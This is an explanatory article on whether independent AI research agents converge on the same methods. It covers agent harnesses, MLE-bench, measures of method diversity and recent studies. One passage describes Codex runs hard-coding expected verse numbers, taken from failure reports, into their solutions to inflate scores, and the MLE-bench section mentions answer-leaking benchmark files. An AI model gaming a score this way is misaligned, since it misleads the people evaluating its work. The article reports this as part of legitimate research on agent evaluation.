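# Why independent AI coding agents settle on similar methods, and what this means for automated research

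## What is an AI research agent, and in what senses can two of them converge?

An AI research agent is a computer system that carries out experiments without a person directing each step. A language model writes the plans and the code, and a program around the model runs the code and returns the results. Given a goal that a computer can measure, such as a more accurate classifier or a faster piece of software, the agent proposes a change, programs it, tests it and tries again. Much of this work concerns machine learning itself, because those experiments can be run entirely on a computer.

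In a well-known example from March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left a coding agent to work for two days on training a small language model. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened the training. The same 20 changes made a larger model train 11 percent faster. Karpathy named the system "autoresearch", and "autoresearch loop" now refers to the general cycle of changing a program, measuring its score, keeping the change if the score improved, and repeating.

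Agents are easy to copy, so it is natural to run many of them at once. The benefit depends on whether they try different things. A hundred agents that all settle on one method do not explore a hundred times as much as a single agent, and if the method is poor, they all fail. Researchers have therefore begun to measure how alike the agents' choices are. The result depends a good deal on how "agent" and "alike" are defined.

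### Model, harness and run

The program around the model is called the harness (some papers write "scaffold"). It contains the standing instructions, the tools, the record of earlier attempts and the rules for choosing the next step. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) defines a research agent as a model plus an outer loop (the harness).

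The harness can matter as much as the model. *Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in four harnesses on 16 machine-learning competitions. A result earned a medal if it would have placed high among the human entrants. The model earned a medal 77.1 percent of the time in DeepSeek's own harness and 37.5 percent of the time in another, ML-Master 2.0, even though ML-Master 2.0 had 24 hours per task and DeepSeek's harness had six. An older, weaker DeepSeek model did better in one of the outside harnesses than in DeepSeek's own. A result about "DeepSeek agents" is therefore a result about a DeepSeek model in a particular harness.

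A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from an empty start to the end of its budget. Two runs of the same agent usually differ, because the model generates text partly at random and a small difference early on can lead to different experiments later.

For example, one task in *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) is to find the smallest image classifier that reaches a target accuracy on CIFAR, a standard collection of tiny labelled photographs. At the start of a cycle, the model reads the task and whatever the harness has kept of its earlier work. Suppose the best program so far trains a convolutional network, an image model that slides small filters across the picture, and that the network's accuracy is well above the target. The model proposes halving the number of filters in the last layers and edits the training script. The harness runs the script and, some minutes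 later, returns the new network's accuracy and size. The agent keeps the edit if the smaller network still reaches the target, and otherwise restores the earlier version. Either way, it logs the idea and the outcome, and the next cycle begins.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes much the same loop in seven steps, with a fixed time limit on every experiment so that one bad idea cannot use up the budget. Under the keep-or-discard rule, the measured score can only go up. But the rule can also discard a completely different approach that would win after ten rounds of tuning, because that approach may well lose its first comparison with a program that has already had ten rounds.

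In Cai and colleagues' CIFAR experiments, a typical run with GPT-5.5 took 45 hours of working time and cost about $310 in model use. In a run that long, the history outgrows the context, which is the text the model can see when it chooses its next step, so the harness has to drop or shorten something. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) changed only how the harness does this. Their baseline discarded the oldest attempts, while a variant kept a short digest of every attempt and let the agent reopen any of them in full. On a set of tasks in writing fast code for graphics chips, the variant raised gpt-6-luna's average speed-up from 1.46 times to 1.74 times.

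### Draft, debug and improve

The loop above keeps one program and edits it, but many agents keep a tree of programs. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes this design in detail. Each node of the tree is a complete Python script, and each branch is a change to one. At each step, the model drafts, debugs or improves a script. Drafting means writing a new solution from scratch, beginning with a brief plan. Debugging means repairing a script that crashed without changing its approach. Improving means making exactly one change to a working script, such as using a different optimiser, so that the effect of the change can be measured. In an example from Audran-Reiss and colleagues, an agent has to classify toxic comments. It drafts a program that retrains a language model end to end, fixes the bug that made the program fail, and then improves the result step by step.

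A fixed rule in the harness, and not the model, picks the operation. In the version that *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) examines, the agent first writes five drafts. After that, chance decides between repairing a broken script and improving the best working one, until the tree holds 30 scripts. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, restate this as a search problem with two separable parts, the operations and the policy that says where to apply them. AIDE's policy is greedy. If F(v) stands for the average score of script v on held-out slices of the training data, the agent improves

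v* = arg max F(v),

the script with the highest F so far. Other harnesses use the same operations under other names; Tam and colleagues call them "propose new", "debug current" and "refine current".

The rule matters for convergence because new kinds of method enter the tree mainly through drafts. Once AIDE has its five drafts, it writes another only if every existing script is broken. Otherwise, it repairs a broken script or makes a single change to the best one so far. When a run stops trying new approaches, the cause may therefore be the rule rather than the model.

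### MLE-bench

Many studies of research agents use *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a set of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. The tasks include recognising dog breeds, predicting taxi fares and picking out whale calls in recordings. The agent receives the description and the data, normally works for up to 24 hours, and submits a file of predictions. Grading code places the file on the competition's old leaderboard and awards bronze, silver or gold by Kaggle's rules. Bronze requires a place in the top 10 percent if a thousand or more teams took part, but only the top 40 percent if there were fewer than 250. The main score is the share of attempts that earn any medal. A subset of 22 easier tasks, MLE-bench Lite, costs less to run.

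When MLE-bench launched in October 2024, the best agent, OpenAI's o1-preview in the AIDE harness, won medals in 16.9 percent of attempts. By October 2026, Li and colleagues had reached 78.2 percent with two agents that take turns working on the same files, and *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports 76.0 percent with a 48-hour budget. Findings from 2024 and 2025 therefore describe much weaker agents than today's.

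In the launch results, o1-preview's figure doubled to 34.1 percent when Chan and colleagues counted a competition as won if any of eight attempts earned a medal. The attempts therefore did not all converge on the same result, since eight identical runs would have scored no higher than one.

An agent's medals are weak evidence about its methods. *MLE-World* (2026) points out that 150 teams share a perfect score on the task of spotting cactuses in aerial photographs, so a submission at 0.99996 wins no medal. One of two nearly identical programs can therefore win a medal while the other doesn't. Some tasks also have files that give away the answers, and the repository of OpenAI's *MLE-bench* lists several of them. In one, on requests for free pizza, a single field reveals the outcome. Any two agents that notice the field will probably build the same solution around it.

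### Four things that can coincide

Agents may choose the same research question. MLE-bench cannot measure this, because its tasks supply the question. Observing it requires letting agents choose their own, for example by asking them to find out something useful about small image classifiers. One agent might then study how accuracy falls as the network shrinks, and another how mislabelled photographs affect training.

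Agents working on the same question may also choose the same method family, a class of approaches that share a central idea. Convolutional networks are one family. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the ones before it, are another. How finely to divide methods into families is partly a matter of taste, and the choice can change whether two agents count as agreeing. Audran-Reiss and colleagues record both the broad approach (a convolutional network) and the specific model (EfficientNet, one design of that kind). If one agent trains EfficientNet and another trains ResNet, a different convolutional design, they match on the broad approach but not on the specific model. Calculating a measure of variety from these labels requires further choices.

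Agents can also converge in the details of their code, which is different from converging on a method. Chan and colleagues treat similar code as a sign of plagiarism. They use a program to compare each agent's code with the 50 leading public solutions to the competition, and they disqualify an attempt if the similarity is above 60 percent. But two programs can use the same method without sharing a line of code, and one agent's programs may share a layout even when their methods differ. Cai and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite each program as a plain specification before they compared approaches.

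Finally, agents can make the same errors. In one experiment, Audran-Reiss and colleagues instructed agents built on DeepSeek R1 to propose similar ideas. On two tasks about converting written text to its spoken form, these agents repeatedly tried to use T5, a language model for rewriting text, and ran out of time. Agents can also share an error without sharing a method. Toledo and colleagues compared agents with different search policies, all of which chose their final program by its score on validation data, the part of the training set that an agent holds back to test its own work. That score was misleading under every policy, and choosing by the true test score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the policy. Shared errors are the most worrying kind of agreement for anyone who hopes that several agents will check one another's work, and a count of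 method families can miss them.

### Between runs and within a run

The word "convergence" can also mean two things. Separate runs, or separate agents, may choose the same method family or research question, which is convergence between runs. Or a single run may stop trying new method families and only refine the one it has, which is better called narrowing.

Runs of an agent can each narrow to one kind of approach without converging on the same one. Cai and colleagues studied eight runs of one agent, built on GPT-5.6-terra, on a programming-contest problem labelled p171. They mapped the programs by how similar a language model judged their approaches to be. Each run tended to stay within one small region of the map, which they call an "idea basin", but the eight runs occupied five different regions, and their final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0. On another contest problem, the runs both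 narrowed and converged, with the two best runs sharing one region and all the others sharing a second.

In the reverse case, agents converge without narrowing. Suppose two agents working on the CIFAR task each try a convolutional network first, then a transformer (the type of network behind language models), then a small network that learns to imitate a large one. Neither run has narrowed, but together they have covered no more ground than one of them alone. The closest real case in the same experiments is a scheduling problem on which the runs varied freely but covered common ground, though the map for that problem was so blurred that Cai and colleagues draw no conclusions from it.

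The difference affects how useful extra runs are. They help with a problem like p171, where each new run may reach a different solution, but they add little when every run follows the same approach.

### What agreement can mean

Agents may agree because the evidence favours one answer, so similarity is not a fault in itself. If boosted trees are the best tool for a small table of numbers, a group of agents that spreads out over six other methods is wasting its time. *FML-bench* (2026), a comparison of six agents on 18 research tasks, found that early convergence was associated with better final performance, while the diversity of solutions had no significant association with it. This is only a correlation, but it is enough reason not to assume that a narrow range of methods is bad.

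Agreement in scores is ambiguous because it can depend on how hard the task is. Cai and colleagues gave three Qwen3.5 models random logic puzzles of adjustable size. Separate runs scored alike when the puzzles were trivial or hopelessly hard, and differed most when the model achieved about half of what a standard solver could.

Agents may also agree out of shared habit. *ScienceFlow* (2026) describes an earlier system whose designers added web search to counteract agents' reliance on familiar, outdated models. The harness can contribute to this habit. With OpenAI's o3 on the 22 Lite tasks, Audran-Reiss and colleagues found that boosted trees and convolutional networks made up 70 percent of first drafts in the AIDE harness. In a second harness, whose prompts encourage variety, the four most common kinds of approach made up 68 percent. Because the model and tasks were the same, the merits of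 the methods cannot fully explain why AIDE's drafts were so concentrated.

Agents may also converge by copying one another. In *Athanor* (2026), a system for research on training language models, each agent reads its teammates' entries in a shared record before it plans its next step. If five of them then pursue the same idea, their agreement is not five independent pieces of evidence for it. The distinction between copying and habit is not always sharp, because two agents with no contact can reproduce the same public solution if it was in both models' training data.

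Experiments can separate these explanations, at least in part. Isolating the agents rules out direct copying. Changing a task so that the usual method no longer wins tests whether agents choose methods based on evidence. Swapping the model or the harness helps show which of them a habit comes from. Because the same agreement may reflect good judgment in one case and a shared blind spot in another, a study of convergence is informative to the extent that it can rule out some of these explanations.

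## How is the variety of a set of methods measured?

Suppose nine agents work separately on the same image-classification task. Five train convolutional networks, two train transformers, one trains boosted trees on measurements from each picture, and one uses nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training picture. The agents have split 5, 2, 1, 1 over four method families. How varied this group is depends on the measure, and researchers use several.

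### Counts, entropy and the effective number

The simplest measure is the number of distinct families, here four. Audran-Reiss and colleagues counted the distinct architectures in the first five solutions an agent planned for each task. Agents built on o3 and gpt-oss averaged 3.5, and agents built on three other open models averaged 2.8. The count is easy to understand, but it ignores how many agents chose each family. A 6, 1, 1, 1 split also counts as four, even though two thirds of the agents chose the same family.

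Shannon entropy takes the shares into account. If p_i is the share of agents in family i, then

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i.

The result is in bits, roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which family a randomly chosen agent picked. In the example, the convolutional networks contribute 0.47 bits, the transformers 0.48, and the two lone methods 0.35 each, for a total of 1.66. Nine agents in nine families would reach the maximum, log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. If only four families were possible, the maximum would be 2 bits. The same split therefore scores 52 percent of the first maximum and 83 percent of the second, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which maximum the study used.

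The entropy H is easier to picture when converted from bits to an effective number of families, 2^H. For the nine agents this number is about 3.2, meaning their choices are as varied as if they had spread evenly over 3.2 families. For the 6, 1, 1, 1 split, it is 2.7.

Variety can also be measured from the chance that two agents chose the same method. The squares of the shares add up to 31/81, or 0.38, and the inverse of that sum is another effective number, 2.6. The sum is the chance of a match when the same agent can be picked twice. Nine agents form 36 pairs, and 11 of these match, ten among the convolutional networks and one between the transformers, so two different agents match with probability 11/36, or 0.31. Excluding repeat picks matters in small groups. If all nine agents chose different methods, no two would match, but the sum of squares would still be 0.11.

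The plain count and both effective numbers are cases of one formula, (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1−q)), in which a higher q gives more weight to popular choices. Setting q to 0 gives the count, letting q approach 1 gives 2^H, and setting q to 2 gives the inverse of the sum of the squared shares. The choice of q can reverse a ranking: a 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 split scores 3.7 by entropy and 2.8 by squared shares, while an even 3, 3, 3 split scores 3.0 by both. A low q is more useful to someone who hopes that one unusual attempt will win, and the squared shares are more useful to someone who worries that most of the agents share a flaw.

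None of these numbers depends on how different the families are. A convolutional network and a transformer count as just as far apart as a convolutional network and a set of decision trees. Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, a study of solutions to programming-contest problems, use a measure that takes similarity into account, the Vendi score. It starts from a table of the similarity between every two of n programs. Dividing the table by n and taking its eigenvalues λ_i gives a set of numbers that sum to one, like shares, and the score is

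exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i).

If programs have similarity 1 within a family and 0 between families, the nine agents again score 3.2. If convolutional networks and transformers instead have a similarity of 0.5, the score drops to 2.9. Jangra and Muresan sampled 50 solutions per problem from each of 24 models. The most varied model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored 4.84 on average, compared with 14.27 for solutions by people.

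### Distances between texts and lists of decisions

Many studies skip families altogether and compare descriptions of the methods. An embedding model converts each description into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with related content tend to point in similar directions. The cosine distance between descriptions u and v is

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

and the measure of variety is the average of d over all pairs. In the example, an ideal embedding with distance 0 within a family and 1 between families would give 25/36, or 0.69, which is the chance that two different agents disagree. Real embeddings give values in between.

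Groups with very different structures can have the same average distance between pairs. If five agents share one method, four share another, and the two methods are 1 unit apart, the average distance is 20/36, or 0.56. Nine different methods, each 0.56 from all the others, have the same average. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, therefore add two other measures in their study of ideas for new products. One is each idea's similarity to the centre of the group. The other is the average link length in the shortest network that connects all the ideas, which is 0.13 for the two clusters above and 0.56 for the nine separate methods.

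A more serious problem is that embeddings respond to wording. For *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) collected ideas for fitness products. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, because they were phrased differently. A model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mention sensors, tracking and an app. When the researchers sorted the ideas into categories instead, people's ideas were still more varied than GPT-4o's, but the standardised gap was only a third to a half as large as with embeddings.

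Terwiesch and colleagues found less reason to worry. When they had all the ideas in their experiment reworded, 80 to 90 percent of the gap in variety between people and GPT-4 remained. The two results are compatible, because rewording removes differences of style, but a kettlebell and a jump rope that both come with sensors and an app will still have similar descriptions. Embeddings are probably reliable for telling which of two groups is more varied, at least when the gap is wide, but much less reliable for measuring the size of that gap.

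Standard measures of code similarity can also rate programs as highly alike when their methods differ. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) gives the example of two route-finding programs that differ in one function name, argmin or argmax, so that one always goes to the nearest point and the other to the farthest.

A list of decisions avoids some of this. For each agent, the researcher records which of a fixed set of choices it made, and compares the lists A and B by their Jaccard similarity,

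J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of choices in both lists divided by the number in either. Say two of the agents with convolutional networks both crop the pictures at random and both stop training early, but use different optimisers. They share three choices out of five, so J is 0.6, where a family label would have recorded plain agreement.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to 174 yes-or-no decisions in statistical analysis, such as whether to include a given country or use a given kind of regression. The researchers gave Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) the same survey data and question that human teams had worked on, which was whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Pairs of statistical models by Codex had a median similarity of 0.70, compared with about 0.45 for Claude Code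 and for the human teams.

Alizadeh and colleagues nonetheless conclude that Codex matches the human teams in methodological diversity. That fits the number of statistical models, 17.9 per Codex run and 15.9 per team, but is hard to reconcile with the Jaccard figures. Those figures also have a weakness, because they compare every pair of models, including pairs from the same run. Both agents tended to repeat checks around one preferred analysis, so part of the apparent agreement between runs is repetition within them. Jaccard similarity also gives every decision equal weight, so changing the whole approach may count for no more than dropping one country.

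### What counts as the same method

With family labels, the answer depends heavily on how finely someone draws the families. Suppose that three of the five convolutional networks are EfficientNets and two are ResNets, and that the two transformers have different designs. The same nine programs then give these results:

| Labels | Split | Entropy (bits) | Effective number, by entropy | Effective number, by squared shares | Chance that two agents match |
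|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network or not | 7, 2 | 0.76 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 61% |
| Broad approach | 5, 2, 1, 1 | 1.66 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 31% |
| Specific model | 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.42 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 11% |

The measured variety of a set of methods depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. For each of 7,623 contest problems, Jangra and Muresan selected two human solutions that looked as different as possible and labelled them at three levels. Only 43 percent of the pairs differed in their overall paradigm, such as simulation. Counting differences in technique as well raised the figure to 69 percent, and counting differences in data structure raised it to 91 percent. The useful level is the one at which methods tend to succeed or fail together, and it varies with the task.

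The result also depends on how borderline cases are labelled. If the two transformers begin with a few convolutional layers, one labeller may class them as convolutional networks, which lowers the effective number by entropy from 3.2 to 2.0. Another may call them hybrids. Audran-Reiss and colleagues use a hybrid class for models that combine several approaches, so two agents in that class count as agreeing even if they combine different things. A labeller can also count one method as two because agents name it differently. For example, one agent may write "distillation" and another "teacher–student training" when both mean training a small network to imitate a large one.

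Language models now do most of the labelling, because the sets are large and people find it hard to judge algorithms consistently. Jangra and Muresan asked six models to rate 100 pairs of programs on a four-step scale from identical to very distinct. They attribute the models' disagreements mainly to where each model sets the boundaries between steps. This is a problem for any measure that counts families, because the count depends on those boundaries. A sensible check is to repeat the labelling with another model. Deng and colleagues did this using a list of categories they had revised by hand, and their findings held.

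Human labels don't always agree with automatic measures. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), programmers solved problems with and without a language model's help. On algorithmic problems, code embeddings showed a narrower range of solutions when programmers had help. Two researchers counted the ideas by hand and found 18 unique ones in each condition overall. On the algorithmic problems, they found only slightly more ideas when programmers worked without help.

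The measurement also depends on whether the labels describe plans or finished code. Audran-Reiss and colleagues label plans, which suits a study of ideas, but an agent may plan five architectures and get only two of them to run, and differences between plans may only reflect their length. Alizadeh and colleagues could compare the two stages. The plans implied 20.3 statistical models per run for Claude Code, 18.6 for Codex and 9.8 for the human teams. In the executed code, Codex was close to the human teams, and Claude Code ran about three times as many models as either. Some methods, such as a check that leaves out one country at a time, appeared in 90 percent of Claude Code's plans and in none of the human teams' plans.

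Pooling several tasks makes an agent's methods look more varied than they are on any one task. An agent that always uses boosted trees for tables and convolutional networks for photographs has an entropy of 1 bit over an equal mix of the two kinds of task, but zero on each task. Audran-Reiss and colleagues found that these two families made up 70 percent of AIDE's drafts, but they pooled 22 tasks, so that share partly reflects the mix of tasks. They also counted the distinct architectures per task, which avoids this problem.

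### The number of agents

Larger groups find more families even if the agents' habits stay the same. If every agent chooses independently with probabilities 5/9, 2/9, 1/9 and 1/9, three agents will cover 2.0 families on average, nine will cover 3.2 and thirty will cover 3.9. Entropy has a similar bias. Three agents cannot exceed log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, so three agents that disagree completely score below the nine in the example. The chance that two different agents match does not have this bias, because its expected value is the same for a group of any size.

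The number of people or agents sampled can change both the count of distinct ideas and the measured gap between two groups. Deng and colleagues classified each fitness idea by its field, the need it serves and its form, and counted the distinct combinations. With 99 people and 99 sessions of GPT-4o, each giving ten ideas, the people's ideas covered 208 combinations and the model's covered 89, a ratio of 2.3. In random groups of ten, the figures were 59 and 40, a ratio of 1.5. A study with ten agents therefore can't be compared with a study of a hundred until someone draws equal-sized samples from both.

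Scores for small groups are also noisy. If one of the five agents with convolutional networks had picked boosted trees instead, the effective number by squared shares would have risen from 2.6 to 3.2. Two sets of nine runs could differ by that much by chance. Scores vary less with hundreds of proposals. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compares models' research proposals with published research, generated a second set of 300 proposals for several settings, and its diversity scores changed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

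### What a fair comparison with people needs

An effective number of 3.2 is not enough to show that agents are unusually alike, since nine human engineers might have split 6, 1, 1, 1 across four methods. That requires a comparison with people who received the same task, the same starting material and the same number of attempts.

Deng and colleagues came close to this. They gave people and model sessions the same request, and both entered one idea at a time and could see their own earlier answers. They excluded 22 of 121 participants who had spent more than a tenth of the session on other screens, because someone who consults a chatbot no longer provides a human baseline. In groups of ten, the people's first ideas covered 9.0 combinations and GPT-4o's covered 6.0, so the model's sessions started from much more similar ideas. After that, individual sessions were no narrower than individual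 people, and both added new categories at the same rate, about one per idea.

Many comparisons get the number of attempts wrong. Terwiesch and colleagues point out that earlier experiments compared many ideas from one model session with one or a few ideas from each of many students. When they asked GPT-4o for a single idea in each fresh session, variety fell sharply. A model can avoid repeating ideas it has already listed in the same session, but it can't see ideas from other sessions. Drafts from one research agent can raise the same problem. In the variety-encouraging harness that Audran-Reiss and colleagues studied, the prompt for each new draft describes the earlier ones, so five drafts from one run may well be more varied than the first drafts of five separate runs.

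Published papers are a convenient but weaker baseline. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) matches the number of AI ideas to the number of papers, but those papers were not written for the agents' assignment. Reviewers and editors had also selected them, partly for being new. *IdeaTaste* compares its 300 proposals with everything a research community published in a year, which is up to 17 times as many items. Enlarging the set of proposals to the same size raised the overlap with human research only slowly, so the unequal numbers probably matter little there.

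Alizadeh and colleagues compared 20 runs of each agent with 20 of the original 73 human teams on the same task. The attempts were still uneven, because the Claude Code runs contained 1,058 statistical models and the teams' work contained 342. The agents could also search the web, where the human teams' study had already appeared. The teams did their work before the agents existed, so the agents could not have influenced them, but the teams' study could have influenced the agents.

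### Why low diversity is not a diagnosis

A lack of variety does not show that anything has gone wrong, even when it is measured well and compared fairly. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026), a theoretical paper on how people and AI systems work together, makes this point: "Low diversity is not itself a diagnosis." Even a 9, 0, 0, 0 split could mean that all nine agents had found the best method for these pictures.

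Heydari asks for several measurements alongside similarity. The first is how similar the whole searches are, meaning what each of the nine agents tried and in what order. Nine agents that each tested four families and then settled on convolutional networks are in a better position than nine that never tried anything else, although their final programs may look the same. The second is whether the search still reaches unexplored regions. The third is how much evidence the agents shared, since agents that read the same log or tutorial do not reach their results independently. The last is how much is left to find. Heydari considers similarity alone less informative than a fall in novelty while important uncertainty remains.

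The last of these is the hardest to measure, because nobody knows a method's value until somebody tries it. One could give each neglected family of methods a full tuning budget. This would take a lot of compute, but it would settle whether the agents were right to ignore those families. It would also be fairer than judging a new family by its first, untuned version.

Agreement caused by similar inputs should also be distinguished from agreement caused by similar reasoning. If the agents all saw the same suggestion, their agreement may disappear once they see different ones. If they saw demonstrably different material and still reached the same method, the cause is how they interpret the material, and changing it will not make their methods much more varied.

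Heydari also sets out when it is worth paying for independence. Let g be the immediate benefit of giving everyone the same information, Δρ the extra overlap in later searches that this causes, and ν the future value of each unit of independence. To a first approximation, separate information is better when

ν Δρ > g.

The entropy of the agents' choices is relevant only to Δρ, so the value ν needs its own estimate. Heydari warns against inferring ν from a single case in which separate information happened to work. The proposed experiment gives some groups a common suggestion early and gives the others none. It later puts all the groups under identical conditions, then changes the task so that new exploration is useful. If the groups that shared the suggestion are slower to find new methods, the early exposure did lasting harm.

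## Given the same open task, do independent agents choose the same method?

On most tasks researchers have examined, agents free to choose their method keep returning to a few familiar ones. The main contrary evidence comes from statistical analysis, where two agents at first seemed to vary as much as human research teams.

### One recipe under several names

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) turned five research papers from 2025 conferences into tasks for agents. For each paper, they kept the data, the scoring code and the baseline methods, but removed the paper's new method. An agent had to devise its own method and beat the baselines. The main agent was GPT-5 in a simple harness, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 also attempted the tasks.

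One task concerns continual learning, in which a classifier has to learn new classes in stages without forgetting the old ones. The agents gave their methods names such as ELoRA, RS-LoRA, CoSiLoRA and SACL. ELoRA has two parts. The first is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the network uses W + BA in place of W. The second is a penalty for changing weights that mattered at earlier stages. In its standard form, the network minimises

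L(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²,

where L is the error on the new classes, θ_i* is the value of weight i at the end of the previous stage, F_i is the importance of that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. ELoRA's importance values come from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's predictions react to a small change in each weight.

RS-LoRA combines the same adapters with the same Fisher-based penalty, so at this level of detail the two methods differ only in name. CoSiLoRA also uses adapters and a penalty, but it calculates each weight's importance with Synaptic Intelligence, which adds up how much changes to that weight reduced the error during training. SACL combines the adapters and penalty with distillation, which trains the updated network to reproduce the old network's outputs. Garikaparthi and colleagues then examined more than 20 runs on this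 task, and all of them combined low-rank adapters with importance-based regularisation.

The agents agreed to a similar degree on the other four tasks. For matching pictures with captions, every method adapted the model at test time using entropy minimisation, which concentrates the model's predictions on fewer answers. For explaining predictions about time series, four of the five methods were variants of integrated gradients, a standard method for tracing a prediction back to parts of the input. All three methods for processing materials-science text used hand-written rules to keep chemical names in one piece. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns partly by replaying stored experience, four of the five methods prioritised experiences near critical decisions.

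However, these runs all started from the same baseline code, and Garikaparthi and colleagues think that it often suggested the approach. The prompt strongly encouraged the agents to search the literature for other ideas, but they rarely followed any up. The experiment can't separate the effects of shared inputs from those of shared reasoning, a distinction Heydari draws. Giving different runs different baselines would help.

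The methods that the researchers had removed allow a rough comparison with people. The human solutions also used low-rank adapters for continual learning and built on integrated gradients for time series, so on those two tasks part of the agents' template was what experts in the field were using. On two other tasks, the human solutions were quite different from the agents'. For the materials texts, people collected thousands of documents and trained a model on them, and for reinforcement learning they trained a generative model to produce new experiences. Both take far more work than writing text rules or reordering stored data, so the short budget may have pushed the agents towards the same low-effort options.

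More varied ideas probably would not have made these runs succeed either. In one test on continual learning, the researchers told the agent the central idea of the human method. The agent implemented it faithfully but reached 78.5 percent accuracy, compared with 80.4 percent for the best unaided GPT-5 run and 86.8 percent for the strongest baseline. Only one of the 15 main GPT-5 runs beat the baselines. That run was on the time series task, where it also beat the human method, by 0.589 to 0.463 on one of the two measures. Its method relied on decision margins, as did several others on that task, so sharing a central idea with other runs did not prevent it from succeeding.

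Agents can also agree when they have no baseline to copy. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) started their runs from a program that did nothing. The task came from an application that checks memorisation of the Quran. The program receives an error-prone transcript from a speech recogniser and has to identify the verses recited and divide the transcript among them. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each had three runs, limited to 30 experiments or one hour.

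All six runs arrived at the same four steps. Their programs standardise the spelling, use short sequences of words to find the right chapter, align the transcript with the text of that chapter, and assign each word to a verse. The alignment uses dynamic programming, which builds the best match between two sequences from the best matches between shorter pieces of them. Both agents also found and fixed the same fault in the handling of Arabic vowel marks.

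The problem may have one obvious good solution, so this agreement is probably not just habit. Dynamic programming is a standard tool for lining up a faulty copy with a known original, and the system that people had built by hand for the same application also combined detection with alignment.

The six runs may not have been fully independent, either. They shared one version-control database, so a later run could have read an earlier one's code. In an early attempt at a follow-up study, a Codex run did read a Claude run's unfinished solution, and Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded that attempt. They argue that copying could not explain their main finding about the first six runs, a difference between the agents. But copying could explain why the architecture was the same. This is less of a concern in the follow-up, where each run had its own isolated copy of the files and the strongest runs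 still arrived at an alignment architecture of this kind.

The agents differed in what they did after finding the architecture. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, and its programs contained no answers to particular recordings. Codex continued for 16 to 30 experiments and wrote between 19 and 41 verse numbers into each program. One of its programs paired a garbled transcript directly with the correct verse. On a score where lower is better and an empty program gets 2.0, Codex averaged 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078. But the score came from the same recordings the agents were working on, and the failure reports printed the expected verses.

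In the follow-up, the researchers held back some recordings for a final test, removed the answers from the failure reports and told both agents about the test. The memorised verse numbers disappeared. On the held-back recordings, Codex's average error in finding and dividing the verses was 0.085, compared with 0.121 for Claude Code. Counting method families would group the first six runs under a single method, even though only three of them had memorised answers.

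### How far agents move from known methods

Comparing agents' methods with many published ones gives a more systematic picture. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Designs AI*, did this by breaking each method into modules. For each of six tasks, including identifying birds in photographs and forecasting the weather, language models summarised published human methods and proposed a list of modules with the options for each. Human experts then corrected the list. A method's "algorithmic coordinate" is its choice in every module, and the distance between methods a and b is the number of modules in which they differ:

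d(a, b) = Σ_v 1[x_v(a) ≠ x_v(b)],

where x_v(a) is method a's choice in module v, and the bracket counts 1 if the choices differ and 0 if they match. An agent's distance from human work is its distance from the nearest human method.

As a simplified example, suppose the bird task has four modules: the type of network, how pictures are cropped, the training objective and how predictions are combined. If a published method uses a single transformer, and an agent's method averages the predictions of five such transformers but is otherwise the same, the two methods differ in one module. Differences in settings such as the learning rate do not count.

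The agents were Claude Code with Opus 4.8, DeepSeek 4 Pro or GLM 5.2; Codex with GPT-5.5; Gemini CLI with Gemini Flash 3.5; and MLEvolve, a research harness for machine learning, also with GPT-5.5. Each attempted every task once with a folder of relevant papers and code and once without, for 72 runs in total. A run could submit up to ten successive solutions within 24 hours.

Of the solutions, 45.3 percent had exactly the same coordinate as a known human method and another 28.4 percent differed from one in a single module, for a total of 73.7 percent. The agents seem to have drawn these designs mainly from what the models had learned in training. Five of the six agents could search the web, but they looked for existing methods in only 2 of their 60 runs. When the agents had the folder of papers, they opened only 5.4 percent of its contents.

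Two agents can each be close to a human method without being close to each other, since the bird task alone has 44 published methods. Two other figures bear more directly on convergence. Each run could produce up to ten solutions, which covered a median of only 3.5 different coordinates. On each task, the five most popular coordinates accounted for an average of 59.7 percent of all solutions. This second figure mixes agreement between runs with repetition within them, because a run that submits one design ten times adds ten to the count. Each combination of agent, task and reading material had only one run, so the experiment does not show how much an agent would vary if it repeated a task under identical conditions.

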